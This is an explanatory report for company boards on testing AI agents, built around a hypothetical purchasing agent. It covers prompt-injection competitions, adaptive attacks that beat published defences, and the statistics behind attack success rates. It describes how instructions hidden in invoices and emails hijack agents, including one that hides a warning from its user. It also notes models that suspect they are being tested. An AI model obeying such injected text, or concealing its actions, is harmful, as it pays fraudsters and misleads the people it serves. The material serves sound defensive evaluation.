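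CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms, opened two accreditations in the summer of 2026 that a buyer could easily confuse. "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing" is for firms that use AI in their own work, according to CREST's July announcement (Simpson, 2026). Ten firms have received it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, but it does not show that any of them can test the purchasing agent. "Security Testing of AI", which opened in August, is for firms that test customers' AI systems. Its scope includes instructions, data sources, memory, tools and the other systems that an AI's output affects, Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, according to Compare the Cloud's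 *Testing the testers*. CREST assesses the firm's competence, but the customer decides what the firm tests.

With the right scope, a penetration test can find manipulation, because testers can look for misuse of authorised access and follow an attack as far as a payment. They cannot try every wording, so they can report only how often the attacks they tried succeeded. Such a test in effect includes an adversarial test, meaning a deliberate attempt to make the AI behave wrongly, as well as an ordinary penetration test. OWASP treats the two as separate strategies and recommends combining them.

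### Why the ordinary test is still necessary

Safeguards outside the model depend on ordinary security. The purchasing agent's £10,000 limit protects the company only while nobody can get into the payment software and raise it. The supplier list is useful only if strangers cannot edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity work, because AI systems run on the same kinds of software, hardware and networks as other systems.

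An agent can also make an old flaw more dangerous. Suppose the testers find that one badly formed request makes the supplier database reveal every supplier's bank details. They rate the flaw as low severity because only a few trusted employees can send requests to the database. But the agent can send them too, and it reads email from outsiders. A fraudster could exploit the flaw without entering the network by emailing the agent and getting it to send the badly formed request. The company should ask its testers to reassess any flaw they rated less severe because outsiders could not reach it.

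### Reading the scope

Customers often do not know quite what they have bought. Knowles, Baron and McGarr, in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, found failings in the market at the beginning and end of engagements, which left clients with ambiguous and inconsistent services. A director can learn more from the scope than from the title on the cover. For the purchasing agent, the wording might differ as follows:

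| Clause | Ordinary test | Test that includes the AI's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The servers, network and web pages that the agent uses | The agent as the company runs it, with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions |
| Attacker | An outsider without a login | Anyone who can email an invoice |
| Aim | Gain access or extra privileges | Obtain a payment to an account that the company has not approved |
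| Routes | Network addresses and login pages | Emails, attachments, scanned documents and supplier records |
| Repetition | Confirm that each weakness exists | Try each attack a stated number of times, in varied wordings, and report how often it works |
| End point | Show what access the testers gained | Follow the attack to a payment in a test account, including any human approval and alerts |
| Retest | Repeat the original attack | Repeat the original attack and try new versions of it |

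The exclusions deserve as much attention. A CHECK report must list the machines the customer put out of scope, any sampling, and any restriction that affected the work. OWASP goes further and counts an untested type of threat as a finding. If the report on the purchasing agent lists "responses of the language model" among its exclusions, the test gives the board no evidence about prompt injection, even if the testers found nothing wrong elsewhere.

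## Adversarial testing and the records it should leave

An adversarial test of the purchasing agent produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under stated test conditions. A rate of 5% could mean that experts succeeded once in every twenty tries after a month of work, or that somebody tried twenty tricks from the internet and one worked. A director therefore needs to know how the testers built the test before she can use the rate.

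### Building the test

The testers first choose an unsafe decision from the board's list and define it precisely enough that nobody can dispute whether it has happened. For the purchasing agent, they might choose a payment of any amount to an account that no employee has approved. Ready-made tests often measure something else, such as whether a model will explain how to build a weapon, and an agent that refuses every such request may still pay a fraudster. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly argues that attacks on a bank's chatbot have to concern banking, or their success rate will be misleading.

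The testers then write down what the attacker can see and change. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a three-week public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker insert text in one place, such as the body of a marketing email. The attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. They could not see full descriptions of the agent's tools or send a second message in response to what the agent did. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for this kind of one-step attack.

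For the purchasing agent, the testers could play the outsider described in the company's claim, who sends at most 200 messages a month. The company might also show them the agent's instructions. A real fraudster would have to guess these, but he would have more time than the testers.

Testers should fix the number of attempts before they start, or they may stop as soon as the result looks good. They also need to decide what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 of the submissions succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by the tries, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the submissions would give 12.8%.

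The testers run the whole agent, with the tools, permissions and payment limits it has in daily use, on copies of the supplier list and the payment software. Testing the language model alone would not show whether money could leave the company. The copies also have to look real. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two new Anthropic models expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than the company's other recent models did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. An agent that receives an invoice from "Test Supplier 1" might likewise be more careful than it would be with a real supplier's invoice.

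Finally, the testers judge the outcome by what the system did. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the agent mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks normal to the user. Dziemian and colleagues therefore used ordinary software to check the agent's actions, and an AI judge to check whether its final message revealed the attack. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to count as successful.

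That rule suited a study of hidden attacks, but a board would also want to count attacks that did not stay hidden. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate was 8.5% because only about half of those attacks also stayed hidden. For the purchasing agent, a false payment is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards, so testers should check the test bank account and count every false payment. Where testers have to use an automated scorer, the choice of scorer affects the rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated scorers to identical outputs and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

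### Where the attacks come from

Testers can take their attacks from a fixed list, generate them with software or have skilled people write them. A fixed list is cheap, and the company can rerun it whenever it changes the agent, to check that earlier repairs still work. But the attacks on it are old. The model's developer may have trained the model on them, and a fraudster can use others. Lists also stop being informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they do so well that their scores hardly differ.

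The value of a list of known attacks also depends on which models those attacks have beaten. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, but those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones may therefore get a reassuring result that is very little evidence of the model's security.

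Automated attackers, such as the one OpenAI uses to test its browser agent, revise an attack until it works. OpenAI reports that this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in reports from outsiders. It could also steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated testing had found only simple failures.

Skilled people cost more and vary in ability, but they can use what they know about a business, for example that suppliers often change banks after a merger. Both people and search software can act as adaptive attackers, which study a defence and change the attack until it works. A fixed list of attacks cannot do this, and for some defences the attack success rate was near zero with a fixed list but near 100% with an adaptive attacker.

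### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences that other researchers and companies had proposed. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the 12 are meant to protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model.

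Three of the defences add wording to the prompt. One marks parts of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Against these two, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, a defence against jailbreaks, failed against 98% of adaptive attacks.

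Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. The reported attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, was 2%, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. Adaptive attacks on the other two succeeded in every case the researchers tried.

Four of the defences are filters that try to recognise an attack before or after the model processes it. Adaptive attacks got past three of them about 90% of the time or more, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. The researchers beat one, MELON, in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of how it worked, and in 95% when they used that knowledge. The other was meant to detect inputs that change the model's task, but the researchers still got the model to switch tasks, and it did the new task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with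 no defence.

For the defences against prompt injection in agents, Nasr and colleagues also published results by model. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks. The adaptive figures give the share of scenarios in which search software found at least one working attack within 800 tries:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
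|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

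With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, even when the model had no defence. A company that had used only that attack would have seen a perfect score in every row, and might have concluded that it needed no defence or that the one it had bought was working.

The researchers also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search software both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the software succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the software had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. A company with a modest budget would do well to use both human testers and search software.

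Nasr and colleagues tested whether these defences could be defeated at all, not how hard it would be, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Against the filters, the search software also received the filter's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who emails invoices gets much less feedback, but he may not need many tries. When the software succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 46 tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. The attacker in the purchasing agent's claim may send 200 messages a month, which is more than any of these figures.

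The study has two gaps that matter for the purchasing agent. The researchers left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for current agents. They also left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. The results therefore show how little a company can rely on prompt wording, training on known attacks, and filters, but they are not evidence against limits that do not depend on the model's judgement.

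Some defences also interfered with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defence and only 39% with the Protect AI filter. An agent that refused every invoice would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers should also report how well the agent handles genuine invoices. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

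Developers have since changed how they train their models. Nasr and colleagues note that image models became meaningfully more robust only when their developers searched for new attacks during training instead of using a fixed set. OpenAI now uses its automated attackers in roughly this way. Recent models have better results, but readers still need to look closely at how the developers obtained them.

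### Public competitions

Competitions can recruit hundreds of people to attack one agent, which companies can rarely do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, for prizes worth $171,800. The 44 scenarios covered leaks of private information, forbidden actions and other breaches of the agents' rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in each type of breach that the organisers had set as a target.

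Attacks hidden in documents and other data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into a chat. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a false payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Testers who only chatted with the purchasing agent would therefore be likely to miss the route a fraudster would probably use.

Gray Swan also ran the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with 464 participants and 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, so even at 0.5% they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Their successes also continued at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so at no point could anyone have concluded that they had run out of ideas. One attack template worked with only slight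 changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The 2026 competition also provides a small follow-up to the study of the 12 defences, because it included Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Despite that training, SecAlign-70B belonged to a group of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) that were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models.

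The success rate per attempt was similar in both years, at 3.4% and 3.2%, but this does not show that models' resistance stayed the same, because the second competition used newer models and different scenarios and mostly counted only attacks that stayed hidden. Neither competition found that more capable models were reliably harder to manipulate. Resistance in 2026 depended more on who had developed the model and how they had trained it, so a company should not assume that a more capable model will be safer.

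Competitions have weaknesses as tests. Participants choose which models and scenarios to attack, a few skilled people account for many of the successes, and nobody attacks the company's own agent. NIST nevertheless considers competitions a unique way to assess how AI systems hold up against attackers. Their results are probably the best public evidence a company can consult before choosing a model.

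### How success rises with the number of attempts

Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and report how it did in tests. Anthropic's cards show how the success rate changes when the attacker can try more than once. The figures below come from reports on those cards in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in VentureBeat, and in Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*:

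| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with extra safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

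A director who saw only the middle column would badly underestimate a persistent attacker, but she could not calculate the right-hand column from it either. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 0.38), which is close to the published figure. A hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but the published figure is only 63%. The likely reason is that the 4.7% is an average over easy scenarios, where an attack succeeds within a few attempts, and hard ones, where attacks keep failing for a long time.

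Very different agents can therefore have the same average. Suppose testers hide instructions in 20 kinds of document and succeed 5% of the time. If one kind always works and the other 19 never do, the company can stop accepting that kind. If all 20 work 5% of the time, removing one kind won't solve the problem, and a fraudster who sends ten documents has about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The board should ask for the results of each scenario as well as the average.

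Opus 5 looks like a real improvement over Opus 4.8, because both faced the same benchmark. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is less sound because, according to TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced one on which Claude models had become almost too good to measure. The newer benchmark is demanding, but it is a fixed list of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. VentureBeat reports from Opus 4.8's system card that when an adaptive attacker targeted the model in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The scenarios differ, so the gap between 0.5% and 7.03% is not purely the effect of adapting, but it still suggests that the lesson of 2025 applies to newer models.

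The attack success rate for a single model also depends on which attacks are counted. For Opus 4.5, the rate is 0.5% across all attempts in the 2026 competition, including those by beginners. It rises to 2.5% when only attacks that had already worked on some model are counted, and to 4.7% on Gray Swan's older benchmark of strong attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic report different attack success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an average success rate of 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that the agent reads, and about 0.05% for attacks made directly in chat. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives 20.0% for the same model. Both companies may be right, and a salesperson could truthfully quote any of the three figures, because Anthropic's is the chance of at least one success within 15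 attempts on a different set of attacks.

The best recent results show few successful attacks. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's newer tracker found attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The purchasing agent's owner can reduce its risk considerably by choosing a resistant model, but it still has to test the agent it has built, because none of these figures come from a system with that agent's instructions, tools and supplier list.

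### The test record

Suppose management gives the board this summary of a test of the purchasing agent:

> Our specialists have completed adversarial testing of the AI purchasing agent using the latest prompt-injection techniques. The attack success rate was 0%, and they found no critical issues.

Every sentence in the summary may be true, but nobody could use it to repeat the test or check the result. The specialists might have made ten attempts or ten thousand, on the agent or only on its language model. They might also have counted an attack as a failure because an AI judge rated the agent's reply as harmless.

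A good record need not be much longer:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe decision | Payment of any amount to an account that no employee has approved |
| System | Agent release 3.4, model version of 1 September, instructions version 17, all settings as in daily use |
| Permissions | Reads the invoice mailbox, edits supplier records, pays up to £10,000 per invoice and £30,000 per day; connected to copies of the company's software and a test bank account |
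| Attacker's knowledge | Has seen genuine invoices and the agent's instructions; can email invoices and read replies; has no account inside the company |
| Attacker's budget | Two testers with search software, five working days, 300 attempts agreed in advance |
| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds if money reaches an unapproved account; a finance manager checks the test bank statement |
| Earlier round | 120 attempts on release 3.3, with 9 successes |
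| Repair | Release 3.4 has a new instruction to refer any change of bank details to a clerk |
| Retest of old attacks | The 9 successful invoices, sent 10 times each: 0 successes in 90 attempts |
| New attacks | 300 different invoices, each sent once to a freshly reset copy: **0 successes in 300 attempts**. The agent paid the real supplier 217 times and referred 83 invoices to a clerk |
| Ordinary work | Release 3.4 handled 196 of 200 genuine invoices correctly |
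| Exclusions | Invoices above £10,000, scans and photographs, hijacked supplier mailboxes, dishonest employees, and the clerk's handling of the 83 referred invoices |
| Full log | All 510 attempts, each with the invoice, the agent's tool calls and the outcome |

The version and settings matter because the result no longer applies once the developer updates the model or somebody edits the instructions. The permissions matter too, because an agent that cannot edit supplier records would probably pass this test because of that restriction, whether or not it resisted the manipulation.

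The board can compare the test with the attacker it is worried about if the record states what the testers knew, how many attempts they made and how long they had. Here the testers knew more than an ordinary fraudster and made more attempts than the 200 messages he could send in a month. But they had five days, and a fraudster may keep trying for a year.

The log must include failed attacks, because without them nobody can calculate a success rate or notice that 250 of the 300 invoices used almost the same wording. A complete log also lets someone else apply a stricter scoring rule later without repeating the test. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate applies to a particular session and may not be reproducible, so the log may be the only way to check it. Because the log also contains ready-made attacks, the company should restrict access to it and give directors the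 summary. Dziemian and colleagues took a similar approach, publishing their testing software but giving most of the successful attacks only to the developers concerned and to government institutes.

The record should show the earlier round because a board that saw only the 300 failed attacks would not know that the previous release had paid nine false invoices. The record also shows that the repair was only a new instruction to the model, so the testers had to look for new attacks as well as repeat the old ones. They sent each old invoice ten times because an attack that worked once can fail the next time by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, even though nobody had repaired anything.

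Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers who use an automated judge report its instructions, the model version and the score at which an attack counts as successful. The purchasing agent's testers didn't need most of these details because they checked a bank statement. If they had tested for harmful advice instead, the record would need them. The record should also identify who ran the test and who paid them.

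A director is most likely to find something to ask about in the exclusions. The agent referred 83 hostile invoices to a clerk, and nobody tested how many of them she would have approved. Dziemian and colleagues also disclose that they left a trial round of their competition out of the results, that three models could not take part in the scenarios involving images, and that another joined halfway through. A record with no exclusions should make a director more suspicious, since no test of an agent covers everything.

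## How much a clean test result proves

The purchasing agent made no false payments when tested on 300 hostile invoices. An agent that pays one hostile invoice in a thousand would also give that result about three times in four (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The board therefore cannot conclude that the true rate of false payments is zero, but it can work out how high the rate might plausibly be.

### The upper bound

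Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 5%, all 300 would fail in about two of every ten million tests of this size. If p were 1%, all 300 would fail in 4.9% of such tests.

Statisticians usually reject any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they don't reject satisfies (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%. This is the 95% upper bound. After n clean attempts, it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so a director can work out 3/300 = 1% in her head. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper on interpreting trials in which nothing went wrong.

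The 95% means that if the agent's true rate of false payments were above 1%, a test of 300 attempts would produce at least one false payment more than 95% of the time. That does not give the rate a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the board knew before the test. The formula does not account for the previous release, which paid nine false invoices out of 120 and so gives the board reason for doubt.

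The bound also holds only if management reports every round of testing. Suppose a team makes ten small changes to the agent's instructions, none of which helps, and tests after each one. If the true failure rate is 1%, the team has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean round of 300 tests to show the board.

Directors can apply the same calculation to published results. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. That gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3%, on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed. This is not a bound on the chance that a single message succeeds, and it holds only if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

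### Many small chances

A rate of 1% sounds low until somebody tries repeatedly. A fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the number of clean tests a company needs before it can put the 95% upper bound at each rate, and what that rate would mean against a persistent attacker:

| Success rate per attempt | Clean tests needed | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 200 attempts |
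|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.005% | about 59,900 | 0.5% | 1% |

The purchasing agent's owner wanted to claim that an outsider who sends at most 200 messages in a month has less than a one in a hundred chance of obtaining a false payment. Only the last row supports that claim, so the company needs about 60,000 clean tests. It has 300, which took its two testers five days. At that pace, 60,000 would take 1,000 working days, or about four years, and the agent would have changed many times before they finished. Software could send the invoices faster, but somebody would still have to make them different enough to count as separate attempts.

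Real attempts are not independent, and sometimes this favours the company, as the results for Opus 4.5 showed. If an agent resists an invoice, sending near-copies of it succeeds less often than the formula predicts. In the tests behind NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases. Just two independent attempts would have raised it to 82%.

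### Attackers who learn

A fraudster can change his approach after each failed attempt. Suppose his first invoice announces a change of bank, and the agent replies that it has referred the change to the accounts team. He now knows that this wording triggers a referral, so his next invoice doesn't mention a change and instead asks the agent to correct a typing error in the account number. Because he learns from each failure, his fiftieth attempt is likely to be better than his first, but the formula gives both the same chance of success.

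The fraudster also chooses his attacks differently from the testers. Suppose the agent always obeys requests to correct a typing error, but only one in a thousand of the invoices that testers would write contains such a request. The testers' success rate is then 0.1%, and they have a 74% chance of missing the weakness in 300 attempts. Once the fraudster finds it, his success rate is 100%. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one set of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate for another set, unless somebody can justify an assumption that links them.

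Even among the testers' own attempts, 300 invoices may provide much less evidence than 300 independent attempts would. Suppose the testers wrote 12 basic invoices and made 25 versions of each. If one version fails, the other 24 probably will too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. If the 25 versions always succeed or fail together, there are only 12 independent attempts, and the bound is 22%. Kaur warns that this correction is a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the grouping to calculate the final figure.

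The problem is worse if the testers revised each invoice based on the result of the last one. That is a better way to attack, but Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. After one clean campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 95%, which is almost useless. To lower that bound to 1%, the company would need about 300 clean campaigns, each started afresh by different people or by software with no memory of the earlier ones. At 200 messages each, that is the same 60,000 messages as before.

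### How far a clean result should change a director's mind

Kaur, of the research group at the company APIsec, measures how much a clean test should change a director's opinion, which an upper bound does not show. The method compares two possible systems, a worse one that fails at a rate pᵤ and a better one that fails at a lower rate pₛ. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ for the worse system and (1 − pₛ)ⁿ for the better one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ. The director multiplies her odds before the test that the system is the worse one by this ratio to get her odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves her opinion unchanged, and a ratio near zero nearly rules out the worse system.

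Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. If the worse model fails 0.1% of the time and the better one 0.05%, the ratio for a clean result is 0.77. A director who began by thinking the two equally likely would lower the worse one's chance from 50% to 44%. Even if the better model never failed, the ratio would be 0.59 and the worse one's chance would still be 37%, because 520 requests are too few to provide much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand.

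The same test is strong evidence about more common failures. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio falls to about 0.07, and the director's 50% falls to 7%. A model with a 1% failure rate would average about five failures in 520 trials, so a clean result would be surprising. For the same two rates, the purchasing agent's 300 attempts give a ratio of 0.22, which lowers her 50% to 18%. That is useful if she can accept the attempts as independent.

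Kaur also concludes that at a 1% failure rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4. In 520 trials, the worse model fails about five times on average and the better one between two and three times, so a single failure also favours the better model, but less strongly than a clean result does. For a board worried about fraud, one false payment in 520 attempts is still bad news, because it shows that a working attack exists and anyone who learns of it can use it again. A single failure becomes the stronger evidence by Kaur's measure too when the failure rate is below about 0.13%.

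The ratio a board needs depends on the cost of a mistake. If deploying an unsafe system would cost 100 times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the board begins with even odds, it should wait until the ratio falls to 1/100. If the better system again fails half as often as the worse one, that takes 915 clean trials when the worse system's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Capping the losses from an unsafe system lowers the cost of deploying one by mistake, so the board needs less testing.

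Some failures are too rare for this kind of testing. Kaur supposes that nobody will pay for more than 100,000 independent trials, and asks only that a clean result halve the odds that the tested system is the worse one. Even this modest evidence requires a failure rate above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, a larger test of the same kind is impractical, and the company needs another kind of evidence. The limit depends on the budget, so a company that could afford a million trials would lower it to about 1.4 in a million.

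The preprint's harm rates are assumed rather than measured, as Kaur acknowledges. Its mathematics is elementary, which helps a board because anyone with a spreadsheet can check the figures without having to trust a company's research group. However, the formulas describe chance failures in separate trials, and a determined fraudster does not act by chance. The formulas therefore work best as a check on reassuring claims. If a company's clean result is weak evidence of safety even under these favourable assumptions, it is weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who learns.

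Comparing the attack success rates of two releases takes more trials than setting an upper limit on the rate for one. According to Kaur, a company needs about 3,700 attempts on each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A supplier that says an update has halved a low success rate should be able to show thousands of attempts from before and after the update. Larger improvements are easier to confirm. Attacks on the purchasing agent succeeded in nine of 120 attempts at first and in none of 300 later, a drop that chance alone would very rarely produce if the two sets of attacks were equally strong.

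### Better tests instead of bigger ones

A test is evidence only if safe and unsafe systems would give different results. Suppose the testers collect 10,000 old attacks that no current model obeys. The purchasing agent will pass, but so would a badly designed agent built on the same model. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and another 10,000 similar attacks wouldn't change it. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini was this kind of test, because it failed both with and without defences.

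Skilled attackers can provide much more information than a list of fixed prompts, in far fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and a director who started at 50% would lower her estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe to 10%. A list of fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to give equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If a second independent campaign also failed, her estimate would fall to about 1%.

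How much a failed attack campaign proves depends on its success rate against safe systems as well as unsafe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, five such failures together are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the campaign that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. A loose scoring rule can cause this problem. For example, testers might count an attack as successful whenever the agent's reply repeats the fraudster's account number, but a sound agent would also repeat it when referring the invoice to a clerk. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions under which an attack success rate can count as a measurement of a system's safety at all. According to Kaur, it concludes that comparisons based on such rates rarely meet those conditions.

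Kaur's percentages are illustrative, but a company can estimate the first one for its own testers by giving them a system it knows to be weak. The purchasing agent's owner already has such a system in release 3.3, which paid nine false invoices. It could have new testers attack that release and release 3.4 without telling them which is which. If they break the old release in nine campaigns out of ten and never break the new one, that is evidence that the new one is harder to manipulate. If they cannot break the old release either, they are missing weaknesses known to exist, so their clean result on the new one is little evidence that it is secure.

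The success rate against safe systems is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a system is safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible figure, a cautious choice because it may understate the strength of the evidence.

### When the scorer is wrong

These calculations assume that the testers know which attacks succeeded. The purchasing agent's testers checked a bank statement, which leaves little doubt. Testers of a system that gives advice have to judge thousands of replies, usually with an automated scorer, which makes two kinds of mistakes.

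If 10 of 1,000 attempts (1%) succeed, a scorer that catches 90% of successes will flag nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 30% of the 990 harmless replies, it will add 297 false alarms. Only nine of the 306 alarms, about 3%, will be correct. Testers who report the alarms without checking them would announce a success rate of 30.6%, about thirty times the true rate.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, attribute roughly these error rates to the simple scorers that come with most attack-testing tools, which look for phrases such as an eager opening. In their own work, a tool reported many successful attacks on one system, but most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. They recommend passing every alarm to a second scorer. If 5% of attacks truly succeed, a second scorer that catches 85% of the successes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies would raise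 the share of correct alarms from 14% to 57%. The two scorers have to make different mistakes, so using the same model twice with different wording gains little.

A second scorer saves the testers work but makes a clean result weaker evidence, because the pair catch only 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of successful attacks, compared with 90% for the first scorer alone. Missed successes matter more to a board than false alarms because they make the system look safer than it is. If a scorer raises no false alarms but catches only half of all successes, a clean result from 300 attempts puts the upper bound on the success rate at 2% instead of 1%. If it always misses one type of attack, a clean result is no evidence that the system resists that type.

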